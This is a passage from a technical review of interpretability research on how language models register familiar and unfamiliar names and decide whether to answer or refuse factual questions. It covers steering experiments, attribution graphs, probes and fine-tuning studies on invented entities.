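Che and Li included two positive controls. For one, they built a direction for refusing on instruction from prompts that differed only in whether the prompt told Gemma to answer or refuse. Setting this direction to its natural average for refusals raised the refusal rate by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 new prompts, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect. But they made this edit at the prompt's final token, just before the answer begins, where refusal may be easier to influence than at the name.

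The other control tested subject-verb agreement. A model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Earlier research had identified 147 latents that contribute to this preference in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. When Che and Li swapped all 147 together on new nouns, installation and removal each accounted for about 95% of the difference. The result shows that all three tests can give high scores. It is also a demanding standard for a single entity latent, because it was achieved with many latents across six points in a tiny model.

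The agreement experiment also revealed a technical problem. Researchers can set latents to new values by adding each latent's direction to the hidden state, but when they run the edited state through the autoencoder, the values differ slightly from the intended ones. Che and Li therefore also tried an update that made the values match almost exactly. This lowered installation from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. Later layers use the hidden state, not the autoencoder's values, so an edit that matches the intended values more closely can produce a less faithful copy of what the model normally computes.

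### Different directions for detecting and refusing

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* examines the gap between detection and control by measuring the angle between its detection and refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B. Their cosine similarity is 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Two unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A second detector, built from average hidden states, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

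The angle between two directions is a poor guide to what a model will do. The two detectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.11), although both separated real from fake entities almost perfectly. In Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine between the detection and refusal directions was 0.20, and the model refused every question about a fake entity. An attention head or MLP layer can read one direction and write another, so a signal can cause refusals without pointing towards the words of a refusal. The researchers accept that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work, but they infer from it that Llama's refusals cannot pass through the detection direction, which doesn't follow.

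More direct tests gave mixed results. Removing the detection direction from the hidden state at Gemma's last layer hardly changed the next token, but there were no later layers to use it. Disabling the 500 neurons at layer 15 that best distinguished real from fake entities didn't change the model's behaviour either. This is better evidence that the model doesn't use the signal, although many later layers also contribute to it. The researchers also mention that disabling attention heads that carry a known-entity signal made the model invent more answers. They interpret this as another gap between detection and control, but it would also be expected if refusals depend on those heads.

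Vicentino's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B tested calibration, or whether the model refuses mainly when it doesn't know the answer. Steering one recognition latent did not improve calibration, which is consistent with the weak effects of single latents in Gemma. Disabling 200 latents, about 0.3% of the dictionary, changed behaviour far more than disabling random ones, but the change was an increase in wrong answers. A large effect from disabling latents can therefore come from damage to recall, which counting only refusals would not reveal.

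### Signals spread over many components

Familiarity may still matter to the model despite the weak results for single latents. If a dictionary divides the signal among several latents, swapping one leaves the others in place. Che and Li swapped the agreement latents as a group but the entity latents only one at a time. Swapping a group of recognition latents would be a fairer comparison.

The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. When Che and Li removed the direction for refusing on instruction at one layer and token, refusals fell by only 6 points (2 to 11). Removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45 points (35 to 55). Ferrando and colleagues likewise edited the weights to remove the unknown-entity direction everywhere, and refusals fell sharply. Che and Li did not repeat that experiment. The unknown-entity direction may well matter across many tokens and layers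 even if its value at the end of the name matters little.

In one steering experiment, raising the unknown-entity latent to about 117 at only the last token of the name added 12 points to the abstention rate. The published steering method raised the latent to the same level at that token but also steered along its direction at the tokens that follow, and it added 46 points. The experiments used different samples of questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the published effect depends on steering at the later tokens.

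Other components can also make up for a missing signal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which backup components replaced about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. If the same happened in Llama, the measured removal effect of 0.07 would correspond to an original contribution of 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23. Nobody has measured the compensation for this direction, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

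Che and Li write that a weak result limits the evidence for one claim without ruling out other roles. They tested the unknown-entity latent only for its effect on abstaining. At natural values, it could still reduce extraction heads' attention to an unfamiliar name, as it does under strong steering.

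## Whether refusal is the default that recognition switches off

The steering experiments don't show how a refusal starts. An unfamiliar name might trigger it, or the model might refuse by default until it recognises the name. The difference matters most for half-familiar names. A model that refuses by default could start answering as soon as it recognises a name, even if it lacks the fact needed to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Some other models seem to answer by default.

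### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which their companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers instead of reconstructing a hidden state. It has 30 million units, called features, few of which are active at once. The researchers substituted these features for the MLP neurons to build a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added correction terms for the transcoder's errors.

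With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a constant weight. An attribution graph shows features as nodes and these effects as edges, leaving out nodes and edges that matter little to the output. The researchers label the features by looking at text that activates them, and group related ones by hand.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Some agreement in these tests is automatic, because the method holds features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They got satisfying graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

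### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

In the graph for the start of that apology, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active in text where an assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to answer. They get input from features that respond to the chat format in general, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that they are active by default in any chat. They also get input from "unknown name" features. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate the unknown-name features, which therefore also seem to be on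 by default whenever a name appears.

For the same question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. In that graph, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. Recognition here depends on features for that person, which fits the idea that a model registers familiarity from what it has retrieved about a name.

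A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose the total input to a "can't answer" feature is

input = chat format + unknown name − known answer

and the feature is active when the total is above zero. For Batkin, the chat format contributes 4 and the unknown-name features 3, for a total of 7. For Jordan, the known-answer features subtract 8 and also silence the unknown-name features. The total is 4 + 0 − 8 = −4, and the model names a sport.

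To test the circuit, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model respond with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Most interventions on the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features also had the expected effects.

However, activating the unknown-name features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal. This could be consistent with the circuit, because the known-answer features also inhibit the "can't answer" features directly. In the made-up example, restoring the unknown-name input gives 4 + 3 − 8 = −1, which is still too low. But it could equally mean that the graph is missing something important. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' ordinary activations, so the effects may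 be much weaker at ordinary values, as with the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Each graph also explains only one prompt. In a later review with researchers from four other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe such graphs as traces of one run rather than general algorithms. They report that several groups have rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. Their examples include two-step reasoning, ambiguous clauses and the spelling of words, but none involves refusal.

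### A familiar name and a missing fact

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, it declined, saying that Batson may be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. The chat format and two features for unknown names activated the "can't answer" features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active. When the researchers turned those features on, the model made up an answer, and the effect grew as they raised the activation.

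Haiku was asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy did not write that paper, but it is famous in his field. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active again, though more weakly, and they inhibited the features that promote refusal. When the researchers substantially suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model refused.

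In the made-up example, Karpathy's name might subtract 3 and leave an unknown-name input of 1, for a total of 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. The "can't answer" feature stays slightly active, but too weakly to outweigh the features that push the model to name a paper. On this account, the label "known-answer" is misleading because those features respond to the person rather than to the fact in question, and can be active when the model has no correct answer ready.

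Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't fit the Karpathy error, which Lindsey and colleagues attribute to the model's knowledge that he works on deep learning. This makes it much like the "associated" errors that Cheang and colleagues describe. One wrong answer also doesn't rule out that the model had stored a paper by Karpathy but failed to extract it.

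The case shows how a familiarity signal could cause a false answer, but it is a single example. To show that this is a common cause of errors, researchers would have to measure these features before many correct and incorrect answers about equally famous people.

### A model that answers by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. Its benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Many earlier benchmarks combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, so a probe can appear to detect ignorance when it only detects a recent date. ConfabQA therefore includes obscure questions about earlier events, whose answers were probably in the training data but which the model was likely to get wrong. For example, when asked who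 won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, Qwen confidently named the wrong actor.

| Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model gave 156 wrong answers about events before its knowledge cutoff and never refused a question about them. All 147 refusals concerned later events, and nearly all opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Almost every question in that group names a year. Kazei concludes that cues placing an event after the cutoff trigger refusal, and that the model otherwise attempts an answer.

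The count of 147 is somewhat too high. Qwen graded its own answers, and it labeled one a refusal that falsely stated there was no United States Attorney General as of February 2025, rather than admitting ignorance. A Gemini model with web search regraded all the answers and agreed with 87% of Qwen's labels, but it marked 38 of the answers Qwen had labeled refusals as wrong answers.

ConfabQA also tests obscure facts rather than obscure names. Many of its subjects are famous, including *In the Heat of the Night*, the film for which Rod Steiger won the award. A model with Haiku's circuit might recognise them and answer wrongly, as Haiku did about Karpathy. PopQA is a better comparison because it includes many obscure subjects. Qwen3-1.7B refused only 1.7% of a sample of its questions, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9%. Brzezinka never saw Qwen3 14B refuse, even when the names were invented.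 These results are good evidence that unfamiliar names rarely make Qwen3 models refuse short factual questions.

Kazei presents this as the reverse of the default that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude and Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. But Ferrando and colleagues did not trace a default circuit. Their steering results would fit a default refusal that recognition switches off, but also a refusal that unfamiliarity switches on. In Che and Li's tests, the unsteered Gemma model abstained on only about a third of questions about unknown entities.

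### What the Qwen probe detects

Kazei trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each prompt and compared them with classifiers that had only the prompt's text and simple information about the question. The gap between a probe and the strongest of these classifiers shows how much of the probe's accuracy requires looking inside the model.

The probe distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for a classifier based on the words in the question and 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer". The probe's lead over the classifier was larger on questions about events after the cutoff, at 87.0% against 77.4%, so it detects more than the date. The probe predicted whether an answer would be correct with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the best baseline. On the obscure questions alone, the baseline did slightly better than the probe.

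The hidden state thus indicates that Qwen is about to refuse, but adds little information about whether Qwen has the right answer. The probe had mainly found the first word of the refusal. When Kazei projected the refusal direction onto the output vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as".

For the steering test, Kazei added this direction once, after the last layer at the last token of the prompt. Each row of the table covers 30 questions, and the strengths are given as fractions of the hidden state's average length.

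| Original outcome | Away from refusal (−1.2) | Towards refusal (+0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% refused | 30% refused |
| Refusal | 17% refused, 77% answered wrongly | 100% refused |
| Correct answer | 93% still correct | 57% still correct |

When pushed towards refusal, the model began with a typical refusal word in 97% of the cases it had originally got wrong, but in most of them it then answered anyway. Forcing the first word without changing the hidden state also produced refusals in about a third of cases. When the model was pushed away from refusal, most refusals became false answers, so the refusals had not been blocking correct answers.

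This intervention comes too late to show what makes Qwen refuse, because every layer has already run. Kazei's case for the default rests partly on a sparse autoencoder. One latent was active before every refusal and before 49% of wrong answers, but no comparable latent marked wrong answers. Kazei infers that a made-up answer is an ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing. However, the autoencoder came from the base model and accounted for only half of the variance in the hidden states, so it could have missed a latent that marks wrong answers. Qwen might also have a standing tendency to refuse that is too weak to affect most answers. Tracing the inputs to its refusal latents, as Lindsey and colleagues did in Haiku, would help to test this.

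### Whether post-training sets the default

Kazei suggests that chat training (post-training) determines which behaviour is the default. When Meta trained Llama 3, it looked for questions the model confidently got wrong and taught it to refuse them. Kazei found no such step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, although Google did include examples that encourage refusals when it trained Gemma 2. Size is an unlikely explanation, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused less than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, though on different questions and in Polish. But the model families differ in many other ways, and Kazei acknowledges that a clean test would vary the chat training within one family.

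*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) comes close to that test, using models that answer questions about images. The researchers trained the same starting models with different methods and measured how often they refused when an image lacked the necessary evidence. Under one type of prompt, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%. ORPO, which also uses preferences between answers, did the same. DPO, another preference method, led to refusal rates of 31% and 40% in two InternVL3 models but 89% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SimPO, a related method, changed refusal rates only modestly.

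Post-training can therefore greatly change how often a model refuses, and the same method can work differently on different models. None of the trained models refused any of 176 ordinary requests to describe an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything. But in some cases up to a third of responses both declined and gave an answer. The study concerns missing visual evidence, which a model might learn to recognise without using any signal about unfamiliar names.

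The most direct evidence for names comes from the refusal training by Cheang and colleagues, after which LLaMA declined most new questions about unfamiliar people. A fairly small amount of training can therefore connect unfamiliarity to refusal, but the result doesn't show whether the training created a general tendency to refuse, which familiar names then suppress, or a specific response to unfamiliar names.

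The pickleball example suggests that Haiku's default depends on the chat format, since the model guessed a sport when that format was missing. But the two prompts also differ in wording, and the example doesn't compare a model before and after chat training. Refusals of harmful requests provide some further evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries they had trained only on pretraining text. They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects these to general features for harmful requests, which trigger refusal. Ferrando and colleagues proposed a similar account for unfamiliar names.

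*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tracks an OLMo model's refusals of harmful requests across its published training stages. The base model rarely refused, while all four later versions refused nearly all the selected prompts. A direction whose removal reduces refusals was already present after supervised fine-tuning, though removing it had a larger effect in the later versions. The stages differ in data as well as method, so the comparison can't isolate any one stage's contribution. Repeating the measurements with unfamiliar names at every stage would test Kazei's explanation much more directly.

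### Circuits in newer models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that decide between answering and abstaining in ten chat models. These came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of the response, the researchers compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an abstention:

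Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best abstaining token)

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On unanswerable questions, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. A newer Qwen model abstained most reliably in this test, so answering by default is probably not a fixed trait of the Qwen family.

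Δ is approximately the sum of contributions from the attention heads and MLP layers. These contributions favoured answering through about the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it did abstain, they turned sharply towards abstention only after that point. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models build up a bias towards answering and then correct it late, often too weakly.

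This finding is compatible with Haiku's circuit, although it looks like the reverse. The sum counts only each component's direct contribution to the output words. A "can't answer" feature could be active in the middle layers from the start but affect only later components. It would then not show up in Δ until those components began contributing to the words of an apology.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open or all of them closed. In a typical model, about 5% of the components had gates that did not end up where they were pushed. The researchers call components whose gates stayed open commitment-promoting and those whose gates stayed closed abstention-promoting.

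Moderate amplification supports these names. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by up to three times raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 41.8%, and amplifying the abstention-promoting ones lowered it to 19.7%. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more often, switching 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The researchers attribute this to the components' role in helping to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. If so, the components do more than push the model to answer, and their name is misleading.

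The unanswerable questions in this study either have no definitive answer or come with a text that leaves out the information needed to answer them. They don't depend on unfamiliar names. The results therefore show that newer models also contain competing influences on refusal, but they don't show that recognising an entity switches refusal off.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety

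If chat training builds a general mechanism for refusing, unfamiliar names and harmful requests might both trigger it. Son, Kim and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. The knowledge version names a target that doesn't exist or that the model can't know about, and the safety version names a real but sensitive one. Each is paired with a control that the model should answer.

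The researchers used chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with copies they had trained further on both knowledge refusals and safety refusals. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the controls from that of the matching refusals at the last token of the prompt. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

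Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction, scaled to length 1, lies along a common direction halfway between them. That is the same result in another form. For a cosine similarity of c, the share is always

√((1 + c) / 2)

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71. The cosine similarity is the clearer measure, and it does indicate a large overlap. The selection of prompts may have increased it, though, because the researchers kept only sets in which all six models refused both the knowledge and the safety version. Many of the knowledge questions also concern sensitive matters such as personal data.

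Probes trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also classified the knowledge prompts with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.86, but probes trained on the knowledge prompts reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on the safety prompts, not far above chance. The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared mechanism. But the knowledge probes may have learned only to detect invented names, which would not help with a harmful request about a real person. Their high accuracy on knowledge prompts, about 0.95, would be expected if invented names gave them an easy cue.

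The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the last layers. In those layers of the further-trained Llama model, the shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and lowered the scores of words such as "sure". The difference between the two directions contrasted words like "presently" with words like "illegal" and "privacy". Steering along the parts specific to each type changed the reason the model gave for refusing. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies why. But the model must register something about an unfamiliar name before it can commit to refusing, so the late layers may only determine the wording of a reason that was available earlier.

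Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a cosine similarity of 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and for safety in Qwen3-4B, well above chance but far below the values of Son and colleagues. Itai and colleagues used pairs of knowledge questions that differ only in the entity, such as "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. The topics may explain much of the gap, since they took their knowledge questions and harmful requests from unrelated datasets. They also compared directions from different layers, which could lower the similarity.

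Even so, steering along either direction affected both kinds of refusal. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model at first replied that it could not recall such a character. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it answered that Emily Lacey played her, though both the character and the actress are invented. A direction unrelated to recognition can therefore make a model answer questions about unfamiliar entities. Steering experiments on familiarity would be more informative if they also tested harmful requests about well-known subjects, where a change in refusals could not come from a change in recognition.

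## Entities learned through fine-tuning or synthetic documents

Famous and obscure names differ in spelling, subject and what people write about them, so a correlation between a model's familiarity signal and training frequency doesn't show that exposure causes the signal. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing entities and controlling the training text about them. Most who have done so wanted to learn how models store facts. Their experiments give good evidence about when a model learns to associate facts with a new name, but much less about whether it also learns to register the name as familiar.

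### One biography, read many times

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of everyone, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked the models about the other half.

When each person had a single biography, the models learned the text almost perfectly. They predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy, yet they could answer few questions about people in the test half. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after reading each biography 1,350 times. What helped was varying the text:

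| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with a fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One, with a random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, with a fixed sentence order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out where the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes at successive points in the biographies. In the model trained on one biography per person, probes could read the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the token just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from details such as the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. When the researchers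 gave the models only a person's name, probe accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the models' answers.

A model can be trained on a name more than a thousand times and still associate almost nothing with it. This matters for the earlier findings on frequency because names that occur often in real text usually also occur in many different sentences, so a count of mentions can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varied contexts.

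The failure is probably less severe in ordinary language models. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people with five varied biographies each to the training data, accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. A model that learns to attach facts to names from some people's biographies apparently does the same for other people, and the web text used to train ordinary models contains many varied biographies.

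Later theoretical work supports part of this account. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a one-layer model, extraction of stored facts improves with more varied pretraining text and more fine-tuning data. Extraction gets harder as the number of ways to express relations grows, and if the model sees too few of them, it can fail to extract facts it has stored.

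### From guessing to overconfidence

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* to track learning during training. Their models had 44 million non-embedding parameters and trained on no biography more than once. The researchers tested the models on sentence patterns that had not yet appeared in training for the person being tested, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating memorised text.

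The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then plateaued before they learned facts about individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the models came to attend more to the name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models with attention patterns copied from a trained one. When the copied patterns came from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. The attention that connects an answer to a name therefore seems to develop before the MLP layers store the facts.

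A model that knows nothing about individuals does best by predicting the overall distribution of values, which makes its average loss equal to the entropy of that distribution. With 200 equally common birth cities, for example, the entropy is log 200, or about 5.3. If the model instead gives one city 90% probability for each person and divides the rest evenly, its average loss is about 7.6, because it is usually confident in the wrong city.

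Zucchet and colleagues found that models were overconfident about people who had not appeared in training. This overconfidence began when the models started to learn facts about the people who had. But the models were less confident about the new people than about those in the training data. This is good evidence that exposure itself can affect confidence, since the new names presumably came from the same generator as the old ones and differed only in whether they had appeared in training. However, the difference is in the models' output, and could come from the facts they retrieve rather than from a separate signal that the name is familiar.

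### Facts that don't reach the name

Both of these studies trained small models from scratch. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, instead fine-tuned a pretrained model, OLMo-7B, on new facts, such as that John Doe lives in Tokyo. They then tested whether the model could infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese.

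They estimated how much each attention head and MLP layer had stored by putting its fine-tuned weights into the original model and leaving everything else unchanged:

stored = R(original model with one fine-tuned component) − R(original model)

R measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. For inferences like the one about Japanese, R was highest in the early and middle MLP layers at the name tokens, where enrichment also happens for real people. Both "John" and "Doe" stored information.

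The model could also learn the fact in other layers. Feng and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen and measured the right answer's rank among a fixed set of options, where 0 is the top rank.

| Frozen layers | Average rank of the taught fact | Average rank of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.2 | 9.25 |

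With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still learned where John Doe lives but mostly failed to use the fact for the inference. If the researchers also froze the embeddings, training left the hidden state at "Doe" unchanged through layer 24. Any familiarity signal in those layers would then also be unchanged, even though the model could now state a fact about him. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model internally represents a new name like a known one.

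*Dynamic Weight Grafting* reaches a similar result by copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original. It finds that the model can retrieve a newly learned fact through enrichment at the entity's tokens or recall at the final token. Either route can be enough on its own, though sometimes both are needed.

Feng and colleagues also tested how a model becomes able to use new facts. They made up two relations, one linking people to cities and the other linking people to animals, and assigned an animal to each city at random. If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, anyone linked to Tokyo by the first relation was linked to the tiger by the second. They trained the model on 80 people. When all the inferences came before the facts behind them, the model later generalised much worse to new people than when the facts came first or the two were mixed. They suggest that a model learns to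 use stored facts when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already learned. If so, how well a model can use facts about a new name depends partly on its earlier training with other names.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. The fit of a linear formula to a relation, measured before fine-tuning, predicted later generalisation better than recall did. It remained predictive after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and the frequency of its subjects.

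### KEEN scores after fine-tuning

Gottesman and Geva provide the best direct evidence on how training changes a reading taken at the name. They tested whether KEEN, their probe for how much a model knows about a subject, responds to new training. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, changing less than 0.5% of the model's parameters each time. They then applied a probe trained before the fine-tuning, so the probe could not adapt to it.

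The share of questions about the target subject that the model answered correctly rose by an average of 0.16, and the subject's KEEN score rose by an average of 0.18. For 256 other subjects, accuracy fell while KEEN scores stayed about the same, so a general shift in the hidden states alone doesn't explain the rise in the target's score. The paper's introduction says the other subjects' scores tended to fall, which doesn't match its detailed results.

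Gottesman and Geva examined 85 of the other subjects, whose accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 without a matching fall in the KEEN score. They took these subjects' hidden states from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model and inserted them just before its last layer, bypassing the layers in between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, nearly to its original level. They conclude that the middle layers still held the information and that later layers suppressed it. Because they chose subjects whose accuracy had dropped, almost any change to the model might have produced some recovery, but this hardly explains a near-complete one.

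KEEN thus responds to training on a particular subject. However, the 20 subjects were real entities that probably already appeared in LLaMA's training data, and the paragraphs contained both their names and facts about them. The probe may have responded to the additional mentions, the additional facts or both.

### New names and old knowledge

Fine-tuning on new entities also affects the ones a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learns new facts much more slowly than facts that agree with what it already knows. As it eventually learns the new facts, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rises linearly.

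Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the drop in accuracy on known facts when a model is fine-tuned on unknown ones, and looked for its cause. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly with every one of several sets of example questions, and as unknown if it answered correctly with none. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. It did not fall when they trained on known facts alone.

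Training only the attention layers taught the model just 1% of the unknown facts and left its accuracy on known facts at 93%. Training only the MLP layers taught it 94% of the unknown facts and left its accuracy on known facts at 78%, nearly the same as training all the layers. Evidently, new facts are stored mainly in the MLP layers, and training those layers causes most of the loss of accuracy on known facts.

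The damage to existing knowledge depended heavily on what the new names looked like. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each of up to a million made-up places belonged to. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. At a million facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by 39 percentage points, but the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4.

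For a finer comparison, they replaced one or two tokens of the city-like names with pieces of identifiers and taught 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Type of made-up name | Cosine similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
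| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as a memory that links each name's internal representation, or key k, to an output direction u for its answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old name by approximately

change = η · [u_y · (u_new − ū)] · (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate, u_new is the output direction of the newly taught answer, and ū is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current predictions. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how much the two names' keys overlap. An identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so teaching the same fact about an identifier raises that score less.

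The model's hidden state for a new name such as Bergadena resembles those for real cities even before the model has read anything about it, so a strong resemblance after training may owe little to the training. Fine-tuning also changes the hidden states of known entities, which further complicates comparisons between new and known names. Kaplan and colleagues measured this change as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a known entity's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, taken at its last token in layer 14. It rose to about 0.11 when the new entities had city-like names and 0.05 when they had identifiers. Self-distillation, which penalizes changes to the model's output distribution, kept it near 0.05 even with city-like names.

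### Attention to names after training

Another possible cause of the false answers is that the model learns to ignore the subject's name. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) shows in theory that training on facts a model has stored poorly can have this effect. The model can then give a generic, plausible answer even when it has stored the right fact about the subject.

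In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made up people with a birth year, death year, major and university, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of them through further pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these known people, except that the questions about one attribute covered only people who were new to it. The model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for known people outside the fine-tuning data. As the share of new people rose, both accuracy and attention to names in the middle and upper layers fell. Adding a small number of questions about known people at the end of training restored much of both.

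By contrast, Zucchet and colleagues found that when they trained their models on new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but attention patterns stayed very stable. They also reproduced the collapse in a simple network with no attention layers. Together with Kaplan and colleagues' results, this suggests that damage to the MLP memory is the more basic problem.

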